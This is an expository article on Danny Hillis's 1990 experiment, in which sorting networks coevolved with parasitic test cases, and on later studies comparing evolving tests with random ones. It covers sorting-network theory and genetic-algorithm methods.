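# Hillis's coevolving sorting networks (1990) and the idea of tests that evolve

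## Sorting networks and simulated evolution before 1990

In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (1990) described an experiment in which two populations evolved together on a parallel computer. One contained sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap operations that put a list of numbers in order. The other contained test cases, which did well when networks failed them. Hillis reported that the best network sorted 16 numbers with 61 operations, compared with 65 for his best network without evolving tests and 60 for the best network then known. The experiment built on earlier work in the design of sorting networks, which engineers had studied since about 1954, and in the use of simulated evolution to search for good designs.

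### Comparators and networks

A comparator, which Hillis calls an "exchange", compares the values on two fixed lines and swaps them if they are out of order, so that the smaller value ends up on the lower-numbered line. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators that sorts every possible input. In most sorting programs, the next comparison depends on the results of earlier ones, but a network makes the same comparisons in the same order whatever the data, which makes it easy to build in hardware and to run in parallel.

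The size of a network is its number of comparators. Its depth is the number of steps it takes when comparators that touch different lines run at once. The smallest network for four inputs has size 5 and depth 3. With the lines numbered 0 to 3, one version is (0,2), (1,3), (0,1), (2,3), (1,2). On the input 1010 it works like this:

| Comparator | Values on its two lines | Lines 0 to 3 afterwards |
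|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 1 and 1, no swap | 1010 |
| (1,3) | 0 and 0, no swap | 1010 |
| (0,1) | 1 and 0, swap | 0110 |
| (2,3) | 1 and 0, swap | 0101 |
| (1,2) | 1 and 0, swap | 0011 |

The same five comparators sort any four values. The first four move the smallest value to line 0 and the largest to line 3, and the fifth puts the remaining two in order. Without the fifth, the network still sorts all 16 possible patterns of 0s and 1s except 1010 and 0101. Ten patterns picked at random would miss that fault about one time in four.

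### How many tests a network needs

Testing a 16-input network directly would mean running it on every ordering of 16 different numbers, about 21 trillion in all. Far fewer tests are needed because of the zero-one principle, the theorem that a network that sorts every input of 0s and 1s sorts every input.

The proof rests on a property of comparators. Let f be any rule for replacing values that never reverses their order. Then min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y)), and the same holds for the maximum, so replacing values before a comparator gives the same result as replacing them after it. Because a network is made of comparators, the same is true of the whole network. Suppose a network fails to sort some list, so that a larger value a comes out ahead of a smaller value b. If we replace every value in the list greater than b with 1 and every other value with 0, the output changes in the same way,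 and a 1 comes out ahead of a 0. Any network that fails on some list of numbers therefore also fails on some list of 0s and 1s. Van Voorhis (1971), in *A Generalization of the Divide-Sort-Merge Strategy for Sorting Networks*, gives essentially this proof and credits it to Donald Knuth.

For example, given 7, 2, 9, 4, the four-comparator network above produces 2, 7, 4, 9, with the 7 wrongly ahead of the 4. Replacing every value above 4 with 1 and the rest with 0 turns the input into 1010, one of the two patterns that the network fails to sort.

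Testing all 2^16 = 65,536 patterns of 0s and 1s shows whether a 16-input network sorts correctly. Seventeen of these tests are unnecessary because their patterns are already sorted (no 0s, one 0, and so on up to sixteen), and comparators don't change sorted patterns. In general, a network with n inputs requires 2^n − n − 1 tests, or 65,519 for 16 inputs.

No one can shorten this list further and still be certain. For every unsorted pattern of 0s and 1s there is a network that fails on that pattern and sorts all the others, as Parberry (1991), in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification*, explains, citing a construction by Moon-Jung Chung and Bala Ravikumar. On three lines, where the formula gives four necessary tests, two comparators are enough to show it:

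| Network | The only pattern it fails on | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1), (1,2) | 110 | 101 |
| (1,2), (0,1) | 100 | 010 |
| (0,2), (1,2) | 101 | 101 |
| (0,2), (0,1) | 010 | 010 |

If a test set omits any one of the four patterns, a faulty network can pass every test. A test set is weak if a wrong solution can pass it, so for 16 inputs any set that lacks one of the 65,519 patterns is weak. Random sampling rarely catches the worst cases. A 16-input network that fails on a single pattern would pass 1,000 random tests about 98% of the time. For larger networks, even the complete check soon becomes impractical. Parberry proved that deciding whether a network sorts is co-NP-complete even for quite shallow networks, which means that no one knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the number of inputs grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

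All this is about being certain that an arbitrary network sorts correctly. A much smaller set of tests, chosen to suit the particular networks being tested, might still catch most of their actual faults.

### The record for 16 inputs

Most work on small networks concerned those whose number of inputs is a power of two, because the best general methods work by halving the input. R. C. Bose and R. J. Nelson published such a method in 1962. It splits the inputs into two halves, sorts each half separately and merges the results. Each merging network is made of three merging networks of half the size. Merging two single values takes 1 comparator, so merging two lists of 2, 4 or 8 values takes 3, 9 or 27. Sorting eight values therefore takes 19 comparators, and sorting 16 takes 19 + 19 + 27 = 65. Bose and Nelson conjectured that no network could use fewer comparators than theirs.

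In 1964 Kenneth Batcher, and independently Robert Floyd and Knuth, found a network with 63 comparators. Batcher saved comparators in the merge. His method takes two sorted lists, merges their odd-numbered items in one half-size network and their even-numbered items in another, interleaves the results, and finishes with a row of comparators between neighbours. One row is enough because of the zero-one principle. A sorted list of 0s and 1s starts with its 0s, so its odd-numbered items include either the same number of 0s as its even-numbered items or one more. With two lists, the odd group has at most two more 0s than the even group, so after interleaving at most one pair of neighbours is out of order. Merging two lists of 8 this way takes 9 + 9 + 7 = 25 comparators, two fewer than Bose and Nelson needed.

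Many people were also wrong to think that 63 comparators was the minimum. In 1969 G. Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year M. W. Green found one with 60. Knuth wrote in *The Art of Computer Programming* that Green "tripled the amount of surprise". *Green's Sorting Network and a Cheque From Knuth* (2016), a blog post that quotes this line, describes a failed attempt to find out how Green had done it. Green's paper explains the first 32 comparators, which have a regular structure, but attributes the other 28 only to "some ingenuity". Knuth's files contained no further hints. Sergeev has since proposed an explanation of the network's structure in *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks sorting 16* (2018).

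In Green's paper, the first 32 comparators reduce the 65,536 possible patterns of 0s and 1s to 168, which matters for testing as well as for design. Seventeen of those 168 are already in order, which leaves 151 unsorted patterns that can still reach the second part of the network. For any network that begins with Green's 32 comparators, 151 inputs, each chosen to produce a different one of these patterns, are therefore as thorough a test as all 65,519 unsorted inputs.

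Hillis's account of the record ends with Green and omits a relevant result by Van Voorhis, who extended Batcher's approach from two groups to any number of groups. Van Voorhis's table of sizes gives 61 comparators for 16 inputs when the method uses four groups. A systematic construction had therefore reached 61 comparators by 1971, the same size as Hillis's best evolved network.

It is much harder to determine whether a network with fewer than 60 comparators exists, because there are so many candidates. For nine inputs, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2014), in *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)*, had to rule out about 2.2 × 10^37 networks of 24 comparators to prove that 25 is the minimum. On 16 lines there are 120 places for each comparator, and so roughly 10^125 sequences of 60. Harder (2020), in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting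 Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, extended the proofs to 12 inputs and remarked that every minimum proved so far had matched the best network already known. This is mild evidence that 60 is the minimum for 16 inputs, but 65 and 63 were also the best known results until smaller networks were found.

### Simulated evolution

Simulated evolution is one option when there are too many possible designs to check them all. It looks for a good design without guaranteeing that it will find the best. By 1990 its literature went back to the early 1960s and included John Holland's 1975 book on what later became known as genetic algorithms.

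The program keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeats the same steps in every generation. It first gives each candidate a score, called its fitness. Selection then removes the candidates with low fitness. The program pairs the survivors, and crossover builds each child from pieces of both parents. With sorting networks, a child might get its opening comparators from one parent and its closing comparators from the other. Finally, mutation makes a few random changes, such as moving a comparator to another pair of lines. The children become the next generation.

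Simulated evolution usually produces a better population, though not always a very good one. Hillis conceded that researchers did not understand well which problems suit the method. Its classic problem is the local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist. Once a population has found one, variants close to it score lower and die out, while copies of it multiply until nearly the whole population is related. Crossover then produces little that is new, because both parents carry much the same pieces. Sorting networks seem especially prone to this because each comparator relies on what the earlier ones have done, so moving one may repair a few patterns and break many more.

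Simulated evolution also needs a great deal of computing, and Hillis had an unusual advantage. In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Connection Machine* (1985), he had argued that conventional computers waste most of their hardware. Because memory and processor are separate, nearly all the silicon sits idle in the memory at any moment while a small processor does the work. He proposed a machine made of very many simple cells, each with its own small memory and its own item of data, such as a point of an image or a transistor in a simulated circuit. Thinking Machines Corporation, which he had co-founded in 1983, released the first model in 1986. It had up to 65,536 processors, each handling one bit at a time and all carrying out the same instruction together.

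Evolution suits such a machine because it can score, mutate and cross over all members of a population at once. Hillis gave typical speeds of 100 to 1,000 generations a minute and described routine runs of a million individuals over tens of thousands of generations. Complete testing still took a lot of computation. Running each of 65,536 networks on all 65,536 patterns would take about 4.3 billion trials per generation. A practical experiment therefore had to use a sample of the tests, and the choice of tests mattered a good deal.

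### Parasites and changing opponents

Hillis turned to evolutionary biology for a way out of local optima, and in particular to W. D. Hamilton, who had argued in papers from the 1970s and 1980s that parasites keep their hosts genetically diverse. A parasite that can infect the most common type of host has the most hosts available, so it spreads, and the common hosts then fare worse than rare ones. A rare type then becomes common and parasites suited to it spread, so no single type of host can take over permanently.

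Hamilton's larger aim was to explain why sexual reproduction exists. Sex produces new combinations of genes in each generation, and these may escape the parasites that had adapted to the parents. Support for this theory has been mixed. Agrawal (2006), in *Similarity Selection and the Evolution of Sex*, noted theoretical work in which parasites often select against sex, but showed that they can favour it if hosts are even slightly more likely than chance to meet parasites passed on by their mothers. Hillis needed only the more modest claim about diversity, which has some experimental support. *Antagonistic experimental coevolution with a parasite increases host recombination frequency*, a study of flour beetles, reports that populations that evolved with a parasite kept more genetic variation than control populations.

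Coevolution is evolution in which an individual's fitness depends on other individuals that are also evolving. Programs with changing opponents are considerably older than Hillis's work, though he often gets the credit for bringing coevolution into computing. Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which he described in 1959 while at IBM, learned by playing against a second version of itself, which took over the learner's method of judging positions when the learner proved stronger. Nils Aall Barricelli, who ran evolution experiments on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953, later had his evolving patterns of numbers compete at a simple board game. In 1987 Robert Axelrod bred strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In some runs, the strategies played others from the same evolving population.

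In each of these programs, a player improved by playing against other players. Hillis instead used separate populations of two different kinds of things, sorting networks and test cases, and the test cases' scores rose when the networks' scores fell.

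## Hillis's experiment, with and without parasites

Hillis saw two ways to search for a small sorting network. The program could keep only networks that sort correctly and look for the shortest, or it could keep only short networks and look for the ones that sort best. He chose to breed short networks because he saw no obvious way to change a working network at random and be sure it still worked. A random change to a short, faulty network gives another short network, and its score shows whether it has fewer faults.

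Trimming a correct network that is slightly too long may be easier than repairing a short, incorrect one. Hillis therefore used an encoding, borrowed from biology, that let networks be longer than the target for a while.

### Chromosomes and comparators

Each of Hillis's networks had its chromosomes in pairs, as most animals do, with 15 pairs per network. Each chromosome was a string of 32 bits, which the program read as eight numbers from 0 to 15. Every two numbers specified the two lines of a comparator, so each chromosome encoded four comparators and the 15 pairs had 60 comparator positions in total.

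To build the network, the program went through the positions in order. Where the two chromosomes of a pair agreed, it wrote the comparator down once, and where they differed, it wrote down both. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, gives an example in which one pair of chromosomes produces six comparators:

| Position | One chromosome | The other | Written into the network |
|---|---|---|---|
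| 1 | (11,5) | (11,5) | (11,5) |
| 2 | (7,9) | (2,7) | (7,9), (2,7) |
| 3 | (14,4) | (3,12) | (14,4), (3,12) |
| 4 | (10,9) | (10,9) | (10,9) |

A network therefore had 60 comparators if its chromosomes agreed everywhere and 120 if they agreed nowhere. Hillis chose 60 as the minimum to match Green's record. Mitchell points out that this also meant the program could not beat the record.

Hillis started from partly random networks. In every network, the first eight pairs of chromosomes held the same 32 comparators, which most of the smallest known networks also begin with. The other seven pairs held random numbers. Two random entries agree about once in 256 times, so a typical network would have started with about 32 + 56 = 88 comparators. Evolution had to make the networks shorter as well as more accurate.

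In each generation, the program first scored every network by the percentage of inputs it sorted, estimated from a random sample, so a network with a few faults still scored well. It then removed the lower-scoring half. A survivor merged each of its 15 pairs of chromosomes into one, taking the entries before a random cut from one chromosome and the entries after it from the other. Each of an offspring's 15 pairs contained one merged chromosome from each parent. Mutation changed one site in a thousand. Hillis does not define a site, but if each of a network's 240 numbers counts as one, there was about one mutation for every four offspring.

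Each network occupied a position on a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges were joined. Networks mated with others nearby, and their offspring replaced them. In Hillis's experience this worked better than mating at random, because different parts of the grid could develop different kinds of network.

### The runs without parasites

The networks shrank even though the score did not reward small size. This happened because offspring are more likely to inherit a comparator when both of a parent's chromosomes carry it. If a network needs both of the comparators at a position where its chromosomes differ, each merged chromosome that it passes on contains only one of them. If its mate has the same chromosomes, the offspring gets both comparators only when the parents pass on different ones, which happens at most half the time. With five such positions on five different pairs of chromosomes,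 at most one offspring in 32 gets all the comparators it needs. Networks that carry their essential comparators on both chromosomes therefore leave more working offspring. This favors smaller networks, because each position where the chromosomes agree adds one comparator to the network instead of two.

Hillis ran this version with 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. Typically one solution, or a few with equal scores, appeared early and spread until it made up most of the population. If there were several, each took over one area of the grid, and crosses along the borders produced offspring that did not work. The population usually stopped improving after that. The best network had 65 comparators, the same number as Bose and Nelson's network from 1962. If that count includes every comparator the program wrote down, the network's chromosomes still differed at five positions.

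Hillis blamed the familiar problem of local optima and tests that had become too easy. After the first few generations, almost every viable network passed most of the random tests, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. A fixed list of hard tests would not have solved this, because a test that exposed flaws in networks in one part of the grid could be easy for those in another.

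### Test cases as parasites

Hillis tried to remedy both faults with an idea from Hamilton's work on parasites and diversity. He put a second population on the same grid, with a parasite at each network's location. A parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test cases. Each generation then went as follows:

1. Each network runs on the tests of the parasite at its own location, and on no others.
2. The network scores well if it passes these tests, and the parasite scores one point for each test that the network fails.
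3. The program removes the worse half of each population.
4. The surviving networks mate with nearby networks and the surviving parasites with nearby parasites. Their offspring stay in the same area, so tests that have just exposed a fault are likely to meet relatives of the network that had it.

The four-input network from the previous section shows why this can help. Without its last comparator, (1,2), it fails only on 1010 and 0101, so it scores 14 out of 16 on a complete test. A test of four different patterns drawn at random leaves out both of these 55% of the time (1,001 of the 1,820 possible draws), and the network then gets a perfect score. A parasite that includes 1010 always exposes the fault.

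Removing the second comparator, (1,3), instead of the last gives a network that also scores 14 out of 16 but fails on two other patterns:

| Network | 1010 | 0101 | 1110 | 0100 | The other 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without (1,2) | fails | fails | sorts | sorts | sorts |
| Without (1,3) | sorts | sorts | fails | fails | sorts |
| All five comparators | sorts | sorts | sorts | sorts | sorts |

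On a complete, unchanging test the two faulty networks tie, and whichever spreads first can remain the more common. With parasites, the more common one is at a disadvantage. If most of the grid holds networks without (1,2), parasites that carry 1010 or 0101 score points and multiply. Networks without (1,3) pass those tests and begin to spread, until parasites that carry 1110 or 0100 score instead. Hillis called this "successive waves of epidemic and immunity". Only the complete network passes every parasite's tests. Crossing the two faulty networks can produce it by adding the last comparator of one to the four comparators of the other.

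In the 2016 Web of Stories interview *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, Hillis described the same process using a landscape in which height represents fitness. A good but imperfect network sits on a small hill. As the test cases evolve to exploit its imperfection, the hill collapses and the population has to move to another one.

Hillis also argued that parasites reduced the computation needed for testing. With 10 to 20 tests per network, a population of 65,536 needs between 0.7 and 1.3 million trials per generation, compared with 4.3 billion for complete testing. It is unclear how much computation this saved in practice, because he does not give the size of the random samples in the runs without parasites.

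A network may get a perfect score only because the parasite at its location is poor, so someone has to test the final network on every pattern of 0s and 1s. Hillis notes that complete testing is possible but does not describe doing it. It is the natural check, since he later said, in Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, that he could not explain how his evolved sorting programs worked.

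### The evidence for the improvement

The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 comparators, one fewer than Shapiro's and one more than Green's. Hillis wrote that these runs were consistently better and faster. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while those with parasites showed no sign of getting stuck after tens of thousands. Dobbelaere, in *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, still lists Green's total of 60 as the smallest known size for 16 inputs, and 57 as the smallest size not yet ruled out.

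An improvement from 65 to 61 is large for this problem, where the record had fallen by only five comparators since 1962. But the evidence that parasites caused it is weak. Hillis does not say how many runs he made with or without parasites, and he gives no averages or graph of progress over time. The number of runs matters because 61 was the best result Hillis had found up to then, and the best of fifty runs will usually beat the best of five, even with the same method. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, complained that Hillis's judgements seemed "rather intuitive and loose".

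The runs with parasites could also last much longer. The extra length may not matter much, because the runs without parasites had usually stopped improving long before generation 5,000. But Hillis could have spent the extra computing time on fresh runs without parasites, each from a new random population, and one of those might have found something better than 65. He does not report such a comparison.

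The most important gap concerns what the evolving tests were compared with. Hillis also tried changing the tests over time and varying them from place to place, without letting them evolve. He described neither method in detail, because evolving tests had "yielded the most interesting results". Yet either method might have moved a population off a local optimum, since a network that does well on one set of tests may do badly on the next. It is also unclear how the tests were chosen in the runs without parasites. Hillis mentions only "a random sample", while Mitchell writes that the program drew a new one every generation. If so, those tests were already changing over time.

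The 1990 results could be explained by evolving tests keeping the population from getting stuck, but a simpler explanation is that any change of tests would have done so. The grid may also have contributed, and later researchers tried to separate its effect from that of the parasites. Mitchell found the idea of evolving tests very appealing but wrote that no one had established its usefulness beyond Hillis's own work.

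### The 32 comparators supplied at the start

Every network in Hillis's experiment started with 32 comparators designed by people, more than half the number in Green's network. In one popular retelling, evolution instead started with random sequences of instructions and turned them into a sorting program almost as short as the best that people had written. Hillis did not lock the 32 comparators in place, so mutation could change them. If the final networks kept them, evolution found the other 33 comparators without parasites and the other 29 with them. Green had needed 28 and believed that no smaller number would do, according to a passage quoted in *Green's Sorting Network and a Cheque From Knuth*.

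Starting with Green's 32 comparators cut the number of possible sequences for a 60-comparator network from roughly 10^125 to about 10^58. People had also reached 61 comparators from the same starting point. Sergeev describes a network by Van Voorhis, from about 1970, that adds 29 comparators to Green's 32.

Hillis does not list his 32 comparators, but they are almost certainly the opening of Green's network, which he prints. This opening has four rounds of eight comparators. If the 16 lines are numbered in binary, from 0000 to 1111, each round deals with one of the four digits. It compares every pair of lines whose numbers differ only in that digit and puts the smaller value on the line with the 0.

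Later rounds do not undo this order. If one round leaves p ≤ q and r ≤ s, and the next compares p with r and q with s, then min(p, r) ≤ min(q, s) and max(p, r) ≤ max(q, s), so the smaller values remain on the same side. After all four rounds, changing a 0 to a 1 in a line's number gives a line whose value is at least as large.

When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the opening therefore assigns each four-digit number a 0 or 1, and changing a digit from 0 to 1 never lowers the assigned value. This assignment is a monotone Boolean function of four variables. Every such function can occur, because a pattern that already has this property passes through the opening unchanged. The number of possible output patterns therefore equals the number of these functions.

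On four lines, the same construction has two rounds, (0,2) and (1,3) followed by (0,1) and (2,3). This is the network without (1,2) from the example above. It can output only six patterns: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1111. Only 0101 is out of order, so adding the comparator (1,2) completes the network. Ehlers and Müller (2015) list the same six patterns in *New Bounds on Optimal Sorting Networks* and give 20 as the number for eight lines.

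These six patterns are also the key to counting those for 16 lines. Divide the lines into four groups of four by the first two digits of their numbers. Each group must show one of the six patterns. Say that one pattern is "below" another if it has 1s only where the other has them, so that each pattern also counts as below itself. The pattern of group 00 must be below those of groups 01 and 10, and both of these must be below the pattern of group 11. For each pattern, the table gives the number of patterns below it and the number that it is below:

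| Pattern | Patterns below it | Patterns it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 6 |
| 0001 | 2 | 5 |
| 0011 | 3 | 3 |
| 0101 | 3 | 3 |
| 0111 | 5 | 2 |
| 1111 | 6 | 1 |

We can now choose patterns for groups 01 and 10 and count the options left for the other two groups:

- If groups 01 and 10 show the same pattern, the number of options is the product of the two numbers in its row. Over the six rows these products add up to 6 + 10 + 9 + 9 + 10 + 6 = 50.
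- If they show different patterns and one is below the other, we multiply the lower pattern's first number by the higher pattern's second. These products add up to 55, or 110 because either group can have the lower pattern.
- The only patterns that cannot be ranked are 0011 and 0101. Group 00 must then show 0000 or 0001, and group 11 must show 0111 or 1111. That gives four options, or eight because the two patterns can change places.

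The total is 50 + 110 + 8 = 168, which matches Green's figure and the table in MathPages' *Generating the Monotone Boolean Functions*. Researchers now call the opening a Green filter. *Sorting Networks* (2015) mentions another 16-line opening, proposed by Coles, that leaves fewer patterns.

The small number of patterns weakens Hillis's argument that parasites reduced the amount of testing needed. Any network that kept the opening could have been tested completely with 151 tests, one for each unsorted pattern. For 65,536 networks, that is about 10 million trials per generation, only 8 to 15 times as many as the parasites required. Complete testing would not have removed the local optima, because the tests would have been the same in every generation. But runs with all 151 tests would have shown how much of the improvement came from tests that kept changing, and how much from tests that were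 harder to pass than a random sample.

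## What later experiments found about coevolving tests

Hillis's results did not show whether tests have to evolve or only change. Later researchers compared the two directly, though on problems other than sorting. Others studied why coevolution often fails and tried different ways of choosing and rewarding opponents.

### Evolving tests compared with random ones

Pagie and Mitchell (2002), in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, evolved rules for a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together in steps. Their row had 149 cells joined in a ring, each holding a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depended only on its own value and those of the three cells on each side. A rule had to turn every cell to 1 if the row started with more 1s than 0s, and to 0 otherwise. The task is difficult because the correct result depends on all 149 cells, while each cell responds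 to only seven.

The rules were the hosts and the starting rows were the tests. The simplest rules give the same answer for every row and are right about half the time. Block-expanding rules are right 55% to 72% of the time. One of these might answer 0 unless the row contains a long run of 1s, usually seven or more, which then spreads over the whole row. The best rules, called particle rules, use moving patterns to combine information from distant parts of the row, and typically get at least 72% right. Pagie and Mitchell counted a run as successful if it produced a particle rule. They put 900 rules and 900 tests on a grid and ran each of three versions 100 times:

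| Tests | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random rows, replaced in every generation | 2 |
| Random rows in which only the share of 1s evolved | 23 |
| Rows that evolved cell by cell | 86 |

Each rule faced nine tests per generation, or about 40 million trials in a run of 5,000 generations, so the evolving tests had no advantage in computing time. The random tests changed over time and differed from place to place, as in the two methods that Hillis tried but did not describe in detail. On this task, this variation achieved very little by itself.

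The version with 23 successes helps to separate the effect of making tests harder from the effect of aiming them at the rules' faults. Its tests could become harder as the share of 1s moved towards one half, but unlike tests that evolved cell by cell, they could not contain a pattern that exploited a particular rule. Against block-expanding rules, many of the cell-by-cell tests came to contain a "deceptive block", such as a run of 1s in a row made up mostly of 0s. The run spread and the rule gave the wrong answer, an error that only a different kind of rule could avoid. Adjusting the difficulty seems to have helped, but much less than aiming tests at the rules' faults.

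In his master's thesis, supervised by Mitchell, Williams (2004), in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, found a similar advantage on a problem with a known answer. His hosts were formulas made from x, y, constants and the four arithmetic operations. They had to reproduce 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴) to within 0.01 at each of 676 points. A run succeeded if it found such a formula within 500 generations and the formula then survived for 50 more. Williams used a grid of 2,500 formulas and, where the tests evolved, 2,500 tests, each a single point. He scored the formulas in five ways:

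| Tests used to score each formula | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nine evolving tests from its own part of the grid | 39 |
| All 2,500 evolving tests | 26 |
| Nine random points, drawn again for each formula in each generation | 7 |
| All 676 points, with the credit for each point shared among the formulas that got it right | 6 |
| All 676 points, weighted equally | 0 |

Testing formulas on all 676 points, weighted equally, gave the worst results. The best formulas improved only in small steps and never made the large jumps that led to exact solutions in other versions. One explanation, which Ludo Pagie and Paulien Hogeweg had proposed for the same problem in 1997, is that a small sample lets a promising formula survive while it is still wrong on other points, giving it time to improve. The result supports the suspicion that complete testing would not have freed Hillis's networks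 from their local optima.

Pagie and Hogeweg's own results leave the size of the advantage uncertain. They had 9 successes in 20 runs with evolving tests and 7 in 20 with random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Williams traced part of the discrepancy between his results and theirs to where the tests started. Pagie and Hogeweg had started them all at one central point, and when he did the same, his success rate fell to about theirs. He could not explain why random tests had worked better for them than for him.

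### Hosts that fit their tests too closely

A host that does well on tests aimed at particular faults may do less well on ordinary ones. In Pagie and Mitchell's successful runs, the best rules averaged 76% on a standard random sample when whole rows evolved, and 80% when only the share of 1s evolved. The first average covers 86 runs and the second covers 23, so some of the gap may come from weaker rules that would not have appeared without the targeted tests.

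Pagie and Mitchell also took five particle rules from the end of one run and tried them on tests that had evolved much earlier, when deceptive blocks were common. The rules did better on these than on random rows with the same share of 1s. Apparently a deceptive block, such as a long run of 1s, had become a useful clue that the row was mostly 0s, which helps against these parasites but not with the task in general. For most of the run, however, the rules did worse on the current tests than on comparable random rows.

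Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, calls this kind of failure overspecialization and gives the example of evolving tennis players. If one population has slow reactions, the other can win by hitting harder and harder, and may end up with little agility, accuracy or stamina. A more varied opponent would then beat it easily. A complete test at the end reveals any such weakness in a 16-input sorting network, but the cellular automaton has 2^149 possible starting rows, which is too many to test.

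### Disengagement, cycling and mediocre stable states

Disengagement occurs when one population always beats the other. All members of each population then have the same score, so selection cannot favor one over another.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, produced disengagement with a simple game. Each host was a string of 100 bits, and its total was the number of 1s. Each parasite was a pair of such strings, and its total was the number of positions where at least one of the two had a 1. The higher total won. Random mutation alone keeps a host's total near 50 and a parasite's near 75, so the parasites had a built-in advantage. In a typical run both sides started from 0 and improved quickly, but from about generation 75 to generation 450 the parasites won every contest. During that time the hosts' totals drifted back towards 50 and the parasites' towards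 75. When each parasite had three strings, the populations disengaged almost at once and stayed that way.

Sorting networks may face a similar imbalance. A random set of lists is already a hard test for a random network, but a network that sorts most lists takes many generations to evolve. This was probably less of a problem for Hillis, because he used a population of 65,536 networks and started each one with 32 well-chosen comparators.

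In cycling, old strategies return because the opponents have lost the ability to beat them. In the cellular automaton task, for example, suppose nearly every rule always answers 0. Rows with mostly 1s, which these rules get wrong, then multiply. Rules that always answer 1 now get perfect scores and take over, until rows with mostly 0s become common and the process starts again. Scores rise and fall, but every rule is right only half the time on a fair sample. Pagie and Mitchell report that coevolution on this task generally produced such cycles.

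The waves that Hillis described among his sorting networks could have become a cycle too. The two faulty networks in the four-input example can keep replacing each other indefinitely unless mutation or crossover produces a network that passes both kinds of test.

In a mediocre stable state, both sides instead settle at a low level, and neither gains by changing. Two chess players who meet only each other and always agree to an early draw are in this position. Each gets half a point per game, and a player who tried a more ambitious opening would probably lose at first. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, attribute some failures of learning to "collusive suboptimal equilibria" of this sort. Hillis's scoring gave his two populations no reason to collude, since every failed test lowered the network's score and raised the parasite's. But parasites can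 also get stuck at local optima, and networks that pass a poor set of tests are then under little pressure to improve.

### Changing the opponents and the rewards

One remedy for cycling is to keep using old opponents. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew, who developed several such methods in the 1990s, saved the champions of earlier generations and made current individuals play against them. A population that could no longer beat an old strategy then lost points before that strategy could return.

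Rosin and Belew also changed the scoring to protect rare abilities. Normally a host earns a point for every opponent it beats. Under their scheme, which Cartlidge describes, all the hosts that beat a given opponent share a single point. Suppose there are nine copies of the four-input network without (1,2) and one network without (1,3), and the tests are 1010 and 1110. Each network passes one test, so ordinary scoring gives each one point. With sharing, the rare network gets the whole point for 1010, while each of the nine common ones gets a ninth of a point for 1110. The rare type spreads even though the tests have not changed. Rosin and Belew also proposed using the previous generation's results to choose opponents that together challenged every part of the population.

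Williams's fourth version used shared credit with all 676 points and succeeded in only 6 of 50 runs. Its populations remained diverse, so diversity alone was not enough. The tests in that version did not evolve, so it was not a full trial of Rosin and Belew's approach.

Another method, Pareto coevolution, treats the result against each opponent as a separate goal. It removes a host only if some other host does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. In the four-input example it would keep both faulty networks, since each passes a test that the other fails. Cartlidge notes that the set of survivors can become very large and that finding it takes a lot of computation.

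Cartlidge and Bullock tackled disengagement by changing the reward for parasites. Very deadly parasites in nature can die out with their hosts, while the common cold spreads well because its hosts stay active. In their scheme a parasite therefore scored highest when its hosts still won 25% of the time. If x is the share of contests that a parasite wins, one formula with this property is

f(x) = 2x/0.75 − (x/0.75)²

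The score peaks at 1 when x = 0.75. A parasite that wins every contest gets 0.89, the same as one that wins half. In the game with strings of bits, this scoring kept the populations engaged in every run, even when the parasites had three strings, and both sides reached higher totals than before. The hosts still did not reach perfect totals, possibly because the reward discouraged parasites from pushing them further.

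Cartlidge and Bullock then tried the method on sorting networks with 13 inputs and 45 comparators, the fewest known to sort that many inputs. Each network faced one parasite, a set of 40 lists. They measured each parasite's score relative to the best parasite in the population before applying the new reward. They ran each setting 30 times with equal computing time, and checked the best network of every generation on all possible inputs. In populations of 25, the milder parasites led to clearly better networks. The advantage was smaller in populations of 50 and smallest in populations of 100.

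One would expect that pattern if disengagement was the problem, because every member of one side is more likely to beat every member of the other when populations are small. Cartlidge and Bullock did not show directly that their networks and tests had disengaged, and they called the results suggestive but not conclusive.

Pagie and Mitchell also restrained their parasites. A test scored nothing if its rule answered correctly. If the rule failed, the test scored more the further its share of 1s was from one half, which favoured tests that a rule could be expected to pass. Their 86 successes therefore support evolving tests with a limit on difficulty, but only indirectly support parasites like Hillis's, which scored a point for every failure. Williams's parasites were closer to Hillis's, since their score was the size of the error they caused.

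### What the grid contributed

The grid alone cannot explain why coevolution succeeded in these experiments, because the versions with random tests ran on the same grid and mostly failed. But evolving tests often needed the grid to work well. In earlier work on the cellular automaton, Pagie and Hogeweg found that the populations cycled if the program kept moving individuals to random places. Without this mixing, good general rules evolved.

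The likely reason is that a successful type takes over a mixed population quickly, whereas on a grid it has to spread from one neighbourhood to the next while other types survive elsewhere. When the tests change, some surviving hosts can already pass the new ones, so the population does not have to evolve that ability again. But in other experiments by Pagie, the grid preserved many different types that all performed poorly.

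Williams tested whether it matters that formulas face only nearby tests. When every formula faced all 2,500 evolving tests instead, the number of successful runs fell from 39 to 26. In the run he illustrates, groups of tests repeatedly moved from the centre of the problem to the edges, which suggests that the formulas kept losing abilities they had gained. Williams concluded that local tests work better because they can target the weaknesses of particular formulas.

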